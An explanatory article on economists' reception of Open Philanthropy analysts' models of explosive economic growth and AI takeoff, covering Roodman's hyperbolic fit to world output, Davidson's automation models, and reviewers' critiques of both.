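# How economists received philanthropic analysts' models of explosive growth and AI takeoff

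## Who wrote these growth models, and what economics do they use?

Explosive growth means the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Between 2020 and 2023, two analysts at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder in San Francisco now called Coefficient Giving, published a series of economic models relevant to whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause such growth, and how quickly. The funder asked academic economists to comment on some of this work. Economists and analysts have debated the models ever since, and researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that the funder supports, have developed them further.

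These models describe the growth of gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. GWP equals world population multiplied by average income, so it can rise because there are more people or because people are richer.

### Why a charity studied economic growth

Open Philanthropy funds causes including criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and reducing risk from advanced AI, and its staff have to decide how much each one gets. Tom Davidson, an analyst there, explained in a 2021 blog post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, that the case for spending on AI risk is stronger the larger AI's effect on society and the sooner it comes. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had by then drafted a forecast of "transformative AI", which Cotra defined as AI that drives growth in gross world product to roughly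 20–30% a year. Cotra put the chance of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100.

Because Cotra defined the technology by its effect on growth, economics could in principle refute the forecast. Strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would also be strong reasons to think that AI of this kind would not arrive before then, whatever computer scientists thought. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), the full report behind the blog post, Davidson examined whether such reasons exist and concluded that they do not.

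Davidson's position was that explosive growth this century is at least 10% likely, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that it will happen. A funder can act on a 10% chance of something enormous. An economist whose central expectation is 2% growth a year could still agree with him. Part of the later dispute comes from people confusing whether explosive growth has at least a 10% chance with whether it is the most likely outcome.

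### The works and the people behind them

The first of these works was David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published in June 2020. Roodman fitted an equation to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and the fitted curve reaches infinity around 2047. In a report a year later, Davidson started from economists' models of modern growth and worked out what they imply if machines can do the jobs people do now.

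In June 2023 Davidson turned from whether AI could cause explosive growth to how fast AI might advance. Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) and AI that could automate all of them. His simulations gave a median of about three years. The model's main quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If better software halves the computation a job needs, effective compute doubles even with no new chips.

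Epoch AI's staff wrote the code for that model and ran its simulations, according to Epoch's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch's related work includes *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, in which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), with Open Philanthropy's support, weighed the arguments for and against explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Epoch's *GATE* (2025) combines a compute-driven model of AI development with a model of the whole economy, in which investment responds to what AI can do.

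Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling about $47.8 million, far more than any other donor has given. Most of this money pays for things other than growth models, such as data on AI hardware and tests of AI systems. One grant, of $188,558, went to what Open Philanthropy called Epoch's "worldview investigations" related to AI.

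Neither Roodman's degree nor Davidson's is in economics, but Roodman had spent a career among economists. Coefficient Giving's page *David Roodman* lists a mathematics degree from Harvard, nine years at the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, and eleven at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. According to the center, he worked there on microfinance, debt relief and whether foreign aid does any good. RePEc's page *David Malin Roodman*, part of a public index of economics papers, lists a 2004 comment on aid and growth in the *American Economic Review*, written with William Easterly and Ross Levine. It also lists his guide to xtabond2, a statistics program for data that follow many countries or firms over time. He was known as a careful statistician who checked other people's results, but long-run growth theory was new to him.

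Davidson's background was further from economics. According to Open Philanthropy, he joined in January 2020 with a master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford, after working as a data scientist at an education company and teaching science at a British state school. The explosive-growth report appeared seventeen months later. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation whose page *Tom Davidson* lists work he published on the speed of AI progress in September 2026.

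The 2021 report thanks seven academic economists. Four of them commented on it:

- Ben Jones, of Northwestern University
- Chad Jones, of Stanford University
- Dietrich Vollrath, of the University of Houston
- Paul Gaggl, of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte

Three more reviewed drafts in depth:

- Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia
- Philip Trammell, of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford
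- Jakub Growiec, of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics

Several of these people had worked out the theory that Davidson was applying. Chad Jones published the 1995 model that Davidson judged the best explanation of modern growth. The two Joneses and Philippe Aghion wrote the paper from which Davidson took one of the main objections to his own conclusion. Growiec had developed a model that replaces capital and labour with hardware and software. Korinek and Trammell were writing *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey that Davidson used in draft. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper in 2023, and they revised it in 2025.

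Davidson thanks Korinek and Growiec in both of his reports, and Erdil and Besiroglu thank Korinek in their review. These acknowledgements show how small the circle was, but they don't mean that Korinek or Growiec agreed with the work.

### Growth rates and doubling times

At 3% a year, an economy grows by about a third in ten years and takes about 23 years to double. At 30%, it doubles in a little over two and a half years and grows to about 14 times its size in ten. Davidson says that such a decade would hold as much economic progress as the past century did. This is roughly right, since a hundred years at 3% multiplies output by 19. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, and at ten times the pace they would have needed seven years.

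Both of those cases are exponential growth, in which the growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the size of the economy. Suppose an economy's growth rate doubles every time its output doubles. Starting at 1% a year, output takes about 70 years to double. Growth is then 2%, so the next doubling takes about 35 years, and the two after that take about 17 and 9. Infinitely many doublings fit within about 140 years, so output passes every limit before a fixed date. Roodman's equation has this property. He reads the infinity as a sign that the equation stops being accurate at some point before that date.

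### What an economy makes from its inputs

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual one in this literature, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much capital matters. One third is a common choice.

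A town with 1,000 workers, 1,000 machines, A equal to 1 and α equal to one third produces 1,000 units a year. Another 1,000 machines raise output by 260 units, the next 1,000 by 182, and the 1,000 after that by 145. Each extra machine adds less because the same workers have to run them all, a pattern called diminishing returns. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. A billion excellent new ones, given to the workers who need them most, would raise world output noticeably, but after ten billion, another billion would do almost nothing.

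Diminishing returns can stop growth. Suppose the town turns a fifth of its output into new machines each year, one machine per unit, while 5% of its existing machines wear out. At the start it builds 200 and loses 50. The stock of machines grows, but output grows more slowly. By the time the town has 8,000 machines, it produces 2,000 units, builds 400 new machines and loses 400 old ones, so growth stops. This is the core of the model that won Robert Solow a Nobel prize. Saving and investing make the town richer for a while, but after that only more workers or better technology can make output grow.

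Economists measure technology's contribution to growth indirectly. If output grows 3% in a year in which capital grew 3% and labour 1%, then in the formula capital contributes one percentage point and labour two thirds of a point. The remaining 1.3 points, which growth in the inputs doesn't explain, are growth in total factor productivity (TFP). This includes new technology, better management and everything else that statisticians failed to measure.

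### Why ideas are different from machines

If the town doubles its workers and machines together, output doubles to 2,000, because the town could build a second copy of itself next door. Economists call this constant returns. The copy would not need its own inventions, because any number of factories can use the same design at once, which is not true of a machine. Paul Romer, who also won a Nobel prize, built a theory of growth on this property in 1990. Roodman illustrates it with Thomas Jefferson's remark that a man who lights a taper from his "receives light without darkening me".

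If the town doubles its technology as well as its workers and machines, output quadruples to 4,000. Economists call this increasing returns, because doubling every input more than doubles output.

Roodman illustrates the result with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and an output of 1. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Reinvesting that output adds four units to every input in the next generation, taking each from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. By the same rule, it reaches 1,764 a generation later.

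This example depends on every input being accumulable, meaning that it grows when output grows. Machines have always been accumulable because people buy them out of what they produce. Labour was too when more food meant more surviving children, but since about 1880 richer countries have had smaller families. In Solow's model only machines and skills respond to output, while labour and technology grow at rates the modeller sets. Davidson argues that AI able to do people's work would make labour accumulable again.

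### Why ideas get harder to find

In Roodman's toy economy, technology is as easy to double as factories, but the evidence is against this. Research spending and the number of researchers have risen enormously since the 1930s, while the rate of technological improvement has stayed roughly steady or fallen slightly. Each further 1% improvement seems to take more work than the one before.

In semi-endogenous growth theory, which began with Chad Jones's 1995 model, technology grows because people do research ("endogenous" means that the model explains this growth). A constant number of researchers produces ever slower progress, so steady growth needs an ever larger research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu take a figure for the United States from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in which each 1% of growth in research effort yields about 0.32% of growth in total factor productivity (TFP) over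 the long run. At that rate, doubling TFP at a steady pace requires research effort to rise almost ninefold.

Under this theory, living standards should eventually grow more slowly as population growth slows, because research effort cannot outgrow the population for ever. Davidson thought there was about a 75% chance that it correctly explains growth since 1900, so he leaned towards expecting a slowdown unless there was a breakthrough in AI.

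### How easily one thing replaces another

The last concept is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people change the ratio in which they use two things when the relative price changes by 1%. Butter and margarine have an elasticity above 1. If butter becomes 10% more expensive, many shoppers switch, and the ratio of butter to margarine they buy falls by more than 10%. Bread and cheese have an elasticity below 1 for someone making cheese sandwiches. If cheese gets cheaper, they may cut thicker slices, but they won't replace the bread with cheese. Economists call goods with an elasticity below 1 complements.

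This number matters far more when one input becomes very abundant. The table shows how many times larger output becomes when one of two equally important inputs grows and the other stays fixed.

| Elasticity | One input × 10 | One input × 100 | One input × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never double, however much of the abundant input there is, because the scarce input becomes a bottleneck. Davidson again uses the example of a sandwich. If machines make the bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still has to put them together, sandwiches can be made only as fast as that person works.

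In many of the models that Davidson studied, the decisive condition for explosive growth is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above 1, so that enough machines can replace any worker. The Cobb-Douglas formula fixes this elasticity at 1. Roodman's multi-input model uses that formula, so no input can cap output as in the top row of the table. For the 2023 takeoff model, Davidson switched to a formula with an adjustable elasticity between tasks, so tasks that AI cannot yet do can hold back the rest.

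## Does ten thousand years of data show that growth will keep accelerating?

Forecasters usually expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, because population growth is slowing and countries that are catching up with richer ones grow more slowly as the gap closes. Roodman called this view reasonable, but he wanted to compare it with a second forecast based only on how growth rates have changed in the past. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people predict better when they also consult such base rates.

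### One equation for all of history

The technical paper behind his blog post, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from a very short equation:

growth rate = s × y^B

In this equation, y is gross world product, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate is the same at every size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

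Any B above zero makes growth hyperbolic. To find the date at which output becomes infinite, take x = y^(−B), a number that shrinks as output grows. Under the equation x falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. It therefore reaches zero on a date that anyone can work out, and when x is zero, y is infinite. If T is that date, output at any earlier time t is

y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

and the time left, for an economy now growing at rate g, is

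years to infinity = 1 / (g × B)

In a 1960 article in *Science*, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this equation to two thousand years of world population data. They calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, and Roodman takes the choice of day as a sign that they were partly joking. The date passed without any such explosion. Population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and halved by 2020. When Roodman fitted his own version of the equation to population figures up to 2019, the median date for infinite population was 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

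### Adding chance

A plague or a war leaves the economy smaller, and under this equation a smaller economy also grows more slowly afterwards, so one bad century delays everything that follows. Ordinary curve-fitting misses this, because it treats each gap between the curve and the data as a separate error. Roodman turned to the mathematics that financial economists use to price options, which builds randomness into every instant:

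dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first bracket is the earlier equation plus δ, a small, steady rate of loss. The dW is a random shock, up or down, and the terms in front of it set the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the form of these terms partly for convenience, because substituting x for Y as before then produces a process whose probabilities are already known. He concedes that this choice ties the size of the shocks to B and may misstate how random history is.

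He then ran the process forward from 10,000 BCE, when four million people living on $400 a year (in 1990 dollars) produced a world output of $1.6 billion. In a batch of twenty simulated histories, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one, while in others it still had not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual world output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of ten thousand such simulations.

Roodman had hoped that chance would make infinity possible but avoidable. It didn't. Starting from 2019, the fitted process has a probability of about 1 in 10^69 of never exploding, and the median date is 2047, give or take 16 years. That range shows only how precisely the data pin down the median, on the assumption that the equation itself is correct. Random shocks could bring the explosion earlier or later than the median in any one history. The choice of data matters too, and in one case it moves the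 median by 26 years:

| Data, all ending in 2019 | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last row. It leaves out the time before language, when inventions may have spread no faster than families did, and it avoids yearly figures, whose short-term fluctuations could make the estimate of B too low.

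### Why the date keeps slipping

With Roodman's estimates and 2019 output of $73.6 trillion, the equation gives a growth rate of about 7% a year. Starting from that rate, output would reach infinity in 1/(0.07 × 0.55), or 26 years, which is 2046, close to his median. But the world economy was growing at about 3%. Starting from that rate, output would reach infinity in 1/(0.03 × 0.55), or 61 years, which is 2081. Growth would reach the explosive threshold of 30% a year six years before infinity, in about 2040 on the first calculation and 2075 on the second.

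The whole 35-year gap comes from the starting growth rate. The equation sets growth by the size of the economy alone, so it takes no account of how fast the economy has lately been growing. Putting the sizes of earlier years into it shows the mismatch building up:

| Year | Growth rate from the equation | Actual growth over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1970 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
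| 1990 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010 | 6.0% | 3.6% (to 2019) |

The world economy grew faster than the equation predicted during the post-war boom and has grown more slowly since about 1990. The same calculation done in 1970, after a decade of 5% growth, would have predicted infinite output in 2006. Roodman's own estimates also move later as more data is included. His median date was 2031 when he used his preferred data only up to 2000, and 2047 when he used data up to 2019.

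Roodman fitted his model to only the data before each observation, then checked where that observation fell in the predicted range. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low results would come in random order, but a formal test rejects that (p = 0.007). Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, so the recent slowdown might also be a pause. But the predicted date of explosive growth has moved later almost as fast as time has passed, which makes it poor evidence about when such growth will happen.

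Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally. He notes that the equation leaves out the time real innovations take to spread, changes in how much people invest as circumstances change, and the limited flow of energy and natural resources that the economy runs on. In one simulation where production used up natural resources, output took off as before, then collapsed to nothing when the resources ran out. He takes this as evidence that the human economy is unstable and could rise or fall sharply, with AI the most likely cause of a rise.

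Economists, including Chad Jones, have commented on the paper, but no journal appears to have published it. Roodman put it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, six years after writing it, and EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists it as a working paper. A mathematical offshoot, *Sticky Feller diffusions* (Peskir and Roodman, 2023), appeared in the *Electronic Journal of Probability*. It works out how one class of these random processes behaves at its boundary. Its publication is not evidence for the economics, and Roodman found that the "sticky" case had no bearing on his estimates for world output.

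### How good are the ancient numbers?

In September 2020, three months after Roodman's post, the researcher Ben Garfinkel published *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which he called a hobby project that had got out of hand. He examined the sources of premodern growth estimates, including archaeological data that he thought economists had not yet analysed. His main target was a well-known 1993 paper in which the economist Michael Kremer argued that growth had risen in proportion to population size. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

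Roodman's series has similar foundations. Most of his population figures before 1500 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they had "not often" pulled numbers out of the sky. For income, he assumed bare subsistence in 10,000 BCE, used the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows world income per person falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

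Roodman tested whether errors in the old figures matter. He scaled them all down, the oldest by almost two thirds, and the median date moved only from 2047 to 2050. Scaling them all up gave 2043. So the date changes little if the ancient economy was uniformly larger or smaller than he assumed. But Garfinkel thought the evidence fitted a single jump in growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fitted a smooth acceleration, and scaling every old figure in the same direction can't distinguish the two. Roodman's formal test against exponential growth can't either, because it rejects the idea that growth was constant throughout history, which nobody in this dispute believes.

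Garfinkel's case also has a gap. He set out to test Kremer's claim that growth rises in proportion to size, which is the case where B equals 1. But growth could rise much more weakly with size, as in Roodman's estimate, and still head for infinity.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had commented on a draft, replied under Garfinkel's post. He accepted the central point about the data. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for the year 1 would erase the apparent speed-up between the ancient and medieval worlds, and the real error could easily be larger. But he thought that discarding those figures should leave people with roughly the view they held before, and his was that growth had accelerated continuously. A model of separate eras, each with its own steady growth rate, needs more parameters and, in his view, fits the data since 1500 very badly. He also granted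 that the recent slowdown counts against his view.

Once both men had discarded the ancient figures, they disagreed mostly about which story was more plausible to begin with. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had relied on the accelerating pattern in a series of essays about this century, took a middle position. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he called the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit for that pattern.

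If growth jumped in the past, it could jump again. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of steady growth eras, each much faster than the one before, and suggested that in the next era output would double in a matter of days. But past jumps would not give a formula for dating the next one.

### Does a tenfold rise in the past make another one plausible?

In his 2021 report, Davidson used the historical record more loosely than Roodman had. He argued that world growth had already risen from about 0.3% a year to about 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, had a precedent.

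Ben Jones, reviewing the report, agreed that growth had sped up and showed it without relying on ancient statistics. Average income in the United States is now about 100 times the starvation level. At 2% growth a year, income takes about 230 years to rise a hundredfold. If incomes had always grown at that rate, Americans would have been at the starvation level in the 1790s, and anyone living earlier would have been too poor to survive. Growth in income per person must therefore have been close to zero for most of history.

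He objected to comparing past and present growth rates by their ratio. If growth used to be 0.3%, it has risen tenfold. If it was 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise is infinite, so any growth rate, even 300%, would seem to have a precedent. The data support an increase of about three percentage points, and nothing in history resembles an increase of thirty.

Davidson replied by imagining two economists in the year 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so nobody should dismiss another tenfold rise. The other says that this ratio depends on unreliable ancient data, that growth has risen by only 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would be absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that had lasted for several consecutive doublings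 of world output, so that nobody could get a huge ratio by picking a period with almost no growth.

He conceded that the argument came nowhere near proving that 30% growth is possible, and that Jones's point made him less inclined to rely on it. He claimed only that people shouldn't reject the idea just because it sounds crazy. The story of 1600 supports that claim but nothing stronger, because Davidson chose a year just before growth took off. An economist making the first argument in 1960, when world growth was near 5%, would have been wrong for the next sixty years. The figures that the economists of 1600 quote to each other are also the kind that Garfinkel thought worthless.

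### The missing link between output and people

Anton Korinek, who also reviewed Davidson's report, questioned whether growth follows a law at all. His *Comments on GWP Growth* compared growth with the size of living things. Organisms were single cells for billions of years, then multicellular life appeared, and eventually dinosaurs. Extrapolating that trend would predict animals tall enough to grab the moon by now. The growth record may likewise come from several unrelated processes that happen to look like one curve. Korinek put some weight on growth staying exponential, some on it accelerating, and a significant amount on neither pattern lasting. He explained the Industrial Revolution as a structural break, a change in the economy's underlying relationships. Davidson agreed and revised the report to say that all of its growth models might leave out something important.

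Roodman had a theoretical reason for expecting acceleration as well as a statistical one. When he let every input respond to output, including labour and technology, which grow at preset rates in Solow's model, steady growth almost never occurred. The inputs either grew explosively or decayed. This is true even if ideas get harder to find. The parameter φ measures how existing technology affects the productivity of research spending, and a negative φ means each advance makes the next one harder. With Roodman's illustrative numbers, the economy remains explosive unless φ is below −9, and American data from 1930 to 2015 suggest a value of about −3.

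Korinek was unimpressed by the general argument that steady growth requires suspiciously exact conditions. He wrote that any theory that predicts something, including Newton's physics, imposes exact conditions, and that what matters is whether they fit the evidence.

Roodman's model assumes that more output produces more people, a link that broke in richer countries after about 1880. If population instead grows at its own pace and everything else in the model's stability condition stays the same, the threshold for φ rises from −9 to about −1.6. The American estimate of −3 is then below the threshold, so the economy settles into steady growth.

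Davidson's main reason for not trusting such models after 1900 was that they assume labour grows with output. Growth at the technological frontier seems to have stopped accelerating at about the time that family size stopped rising with income, and he saw no evidence for the parameter values that would produce an explosion without the link between labour and output. Roodman answers that steady growth has no good explanation either. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. If population growth were what kept income growth steady, income growth should have slowed too. Defenders of semi-endogenous theory can reply that the number of researchers rose much faster than the population.

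Davidson reads the long record as evidence of how quickly growth could accelerate when more output led to more people. In his view, it can't show when something else, such as AI that does people's work, might take the place of those people. Korinek agreed that growth models cannot predict from past growth when such AI will arrive. He wrote that this would require some slow process by which technology had been replacing labour more and more easily over the past two centuries, and he saw no clear sign of one in the data.

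## What do standard growth models predict if machines can replace workers?

Nobody can tell from past growth when such AI will arrive, so Davidson took its arrival as given. He started with models that economists had built to explain modern growth, added a robot that can do any human job at lower cost, left the rest of each model unchanged, and worked out what would happen.

### A town that builds its own workers

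Take the town from earlier, which stopped growing at 1,000 workers, 8,000 machines and 2,000 units a year. It still invests a fifth of its output, and 5% of its machines still wear out each year. Suppose that someone then invents a robot that does everything a worker does and costs as much as one machine. The production formula becomes

Y = A × machines^α × (people + robots)^(1−α)

With α at one third, the town produces the most when machines make up a third of the total of machines, robots and people. So it replaces 5,000 of its machines with robots. It now has 3,000 machines and a workforce of 6,000 robots and people, and it produces about 4,760 units instead of 2,000. Investment rises to about 950 a year, more than enough to replace the 400 machines and robots that wear out, so growth starts again.

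This time it doesn't stop. The town adds one machine for every two robots, so each new machine comes with new hands to run it. Once the 1,000 people are a tiny part of the workforce, the formula reduces to

Y = 0.53 × A × K

where K now counts machines and robots together, and 0.53 comes from splitting them in the best proportions. Doubling K doubles output. Each year K grows by a fifth of output, less the 5% that wears out:

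growth rate of K = 0.2 × 0.53 × A − 0.05

When technology (A) is 1, the town's economy can keep growing 5.6% a year without new inventions or more people. If technology doubles, the growth rate rises to 16%. Steady technological progress therefore makes the growth rate climb year after year, whereas in Solow's model it only keeps growth steady.

The result depends on saving. If the town invested less than about 9.5% of its output, its robots would wear out faster than it replaced them. Trammell and Korinek found that as people got richer, they would save less and less, and so stop the acceleration, only if they also became ever less willing to put off consumption.

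### Research that gets harder

Technology may not improve steadily, because ideas get harder to find. Davidson therefore added a research equation of the kind that Chad Jones introduced in 1995. In simplified form it is

growth rate of A = c × R / A^d

where R is research effort, c is a constant, and d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson's figure, from the work of Bloom and colleagues, corresponds to a d of about 3.1.

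Robots can do research too. If a constant share of them work in laboratories, R grows as fast as K, which is at least 5.6% a year in the town even without better technology. That is enough growth in research effort to improve technology by about 1.8% a year, despite the rising difficulty. Better technology then makes K and research effort grow faster, which speeds up technology again. A higher d slows this process but can't stop it, because the stock of robots keeps growing even without new ideas.

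The acceleration would eventually stop if there are only so many useful ideas to find, because d would then have to rise without limit. Davidson accepts that technology has a physical ceiling, but he points out that an economy at the ceiling could still grow fast by building more robots.

### What land does to the acceleration

Robots need sites, minerals and energy, and nobody can manufacture more land. If land's share of output is 1−a, the formula with full automation becomes

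Y = A × K^a × land^(1−a)

Doubling K now less than doubles output. Suppose that technology improves at a fixed rate, g_A. In steady growth, K and output grow at the same rate, g, so

g = g_A + a × g, which gives g = g_A / (1−a)

Land keeps growth from accelerating, but the constant growth rate g may still be large. If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year when land's share is 5%, and by 10% when it is 10%. Trammell and Korinek put the current share of natural resources below 5%, with no appreciable rise.

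When robots also do the research, land may not even stop the acceleration. Suppose research effort depends on K^b, because laboratories need land too. Over time K stays in proportion to output, which means that K is proportional to A^(1/(1−a)). Putting that into the research equation gives

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(b/(1−a) − d)

If the exponent is positive, each advance speeds up the next one, and growth accelerates. This happens when b/(1−a) is greater than d.

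Davidson illustrates it by setting a and b to 0.9 and d to 3, which makes the left side 9, easily enough for growth to accelerate. In today's economy, people still do most of the work and machines' share is about 40%. The left side is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.7, so growth doesn't accelerate, which fits what has happened since 1900. Growth accelerates once machines' share passes 75%, so under full automation land could prevent the acceleration only if its share were more than a quarter. Land's share may have been that high in farming economies, where Michael Kremer's upper estimate, based on share-cropping contracts, was a third.

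The table shows the town's growth rate in five cases. The saving and wear rates are the same as before, and the calculation leaves out the original human workers. In the last three columns, robots do the research, d is 3.1, and technology initially improves by 1% a year.

| Years after the robots arrive | Technology never improves | Technology improves 1% a year | Robots do research, no land | Robots do research, land's share 5% | Robots do research, land's share 40% |
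|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 7% | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| 20 | 6% | 9% | 11% | 9% | 3% |
| 40 | 6% | 12% | 23% | 15% | 3% |
| Growth passes 30% | never | year 117 | year 45 | year 58 | never |

Even in the fastest case, explosive growth takes more than four decades to arrive. These dates depend heavily on the price of a robot, which the table sets equal to the price of one machine. In a 2001 paper, Robin Hanson assumed that computers would keep doubling in productivity every two years. He found that using them to replace all labour could raise growth from 4.3% a year to 45%.

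The formula also assumes that land's share never changes. If machines are a poor substitute for land, its share will rise as machines become plentiful, until land limits growth. Trammell and Korinek think that growth would still accelerate for a substantial period before that happened. They note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. Using more energy would still require building more power stations, however, and Korinek suggested in his review of Davidson's report that access to energy might limit the growth of advanced AI in the short term.

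### How good and how cheap the robots must be

The robots don't have to be perfect substitutes for people. In most of these models, an elasticity of substitution above 1 is enough, but economists generally find that the elasticity between capital and labour is no higher than 1 today.

The robots also don't have to be cheap at first. Trammell and Korinek work through a model in which a robot costs many times as much as an ordinary machine. With α at one third, robots become worth building when the number of machines per worker exceeds half the price of a robot, measured in machines. If a robot costs 100 machines, a town with eight machines per worker won't build any. If that number grows by 2% a year, it will pass 50 after about 90 years, and the town will start building robots. Wages rise along with machines per worker, so a machine that can do all human work eventually becomes worth building,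 whatever its price. On this argument, full automation could come without a breakthrough that makes robots cheaper, though possibly long after 2100.

In nearly all of these cases, workers' share of income falls towards zero. Wages are harder to predict. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, wages stagnate unless technology also makes human workers more productive. If robots are good but imperfect substitutes, wages rise quickly as robots multiply, because human work still differs slightly from what robots do. Adding land to the models worsens the outlook for wages, because people and robots then compete to use it.

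Automating research alone has a much smaller effect. If people still have to make the goods, Trammell and Korinek calculate, using Bloom and colleagues' estimate, that long-run growth in technology would rise only from a third to a half of the rate of population growth. Growth would be faster for a time before that, as investment in automated laboratories surged. The large effects in Davidson's argument therefore come mainly from machines that can do the rest of the work, including physical work.

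### Does steady growth need a coincidence?

Davidson also concluded that growth theory gives little reason to expect growth to stay at about 2% a year if such AI never comes. New technology speeds up research by giving researchers better tools, but it also slows research by leaving fewer easy discoveries. In most theories, growth stays constant only if such opposing forces cancel exactly, which economists call a knife-edge condition.

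In the research equation, the knife-edge is d = 0. Take a fixed number of researchers who improve technology by 2% a year:

- If d is 0, they do so for ever.
- If d is 0.1, the rate falls to 1.7% after 80 years and 0.7% after a thousand.
- If d is −0.1, the rate rises to 2.4% after 80 years, and technology becomes infinite after 500.

Solow had made the same complaint in 1994 about a model that needs exactly constant returns to capital, saying that anyone expecting that kind of luck would have to believe in the tooth fairy. In 2007 Jakub Growiec, who later reviewed Davidson's report, proved that a wide class of models needs a condition of this kind.

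Korinek replied that Newton's physics imposes exact conditions too, which shifts the argument from whether such conditions exist to whether the evidence supports them. Davidson is closer to this view than he seems, since he accepts that some exact conditions are reasonable, such as constant returns to factories, workers and land together. Growiec agreed with him in private that not all exact conditions are a problem, and helped him see why. Korinek thought Davidson's report struck a reasonable balance on the question, but wanted a stronger warning that the underlying relationships might change.

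The economist Pietro Peretto claims to have solved the problem. In the economy described in his 2020 paper, *Robust Endogenous Growth*, research would explode if the number of firms stayed fixed, but new firms keep entering and spread the research more thinly, at just the rate that holds growth steady. Davidson was impressed but not persuaded, partly because the model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population and that a government could send output to infinity by banning new firms. He also suspected a hidden knife-edge in firms' fixed costs, which the model makes exactly proportional to the quality of their technology. Peretto confirmed to him that growth would not be exponential if those costs rose slightly less than in proportion.

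As the list above shows, a small departure from the knife-edge in either direction barely changes growth by 2100, so the lack of an exact balance is not by itself a reason to expect dramatic change this century. The estimate of d = 3.1 is far from the knife-edge, and it implies that with a fixed number of researchers, 2% growth in technology would fall to about 0.3% after 80 years. This supports Davidson's expectation of a slowdown without AI, though he says the knife-edge discussion is not a core part of his case for explosive growth.

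### What the economists accepted

Economists had derived the main result before Davidson used it. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in 2017 that automating all production makes the growth rate rise without limit, even if technology improves at a fixed pace. If machines also do the research, output can become infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek treat the first result as robust across the literature, and they reach the same condition for acceleration as Davidson. Trammell had found an error in Davidson's proof of that condition and supplied a corrected proof, so the condition still holds.

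This agreement covers only what follows if machines can replace workers. Trammell and Korinek explicitly decline to estimate how likely any scenario is. Both had also reviewed Davidson's report, so their agreement may not be fully independent, but anyone can check the algebra.

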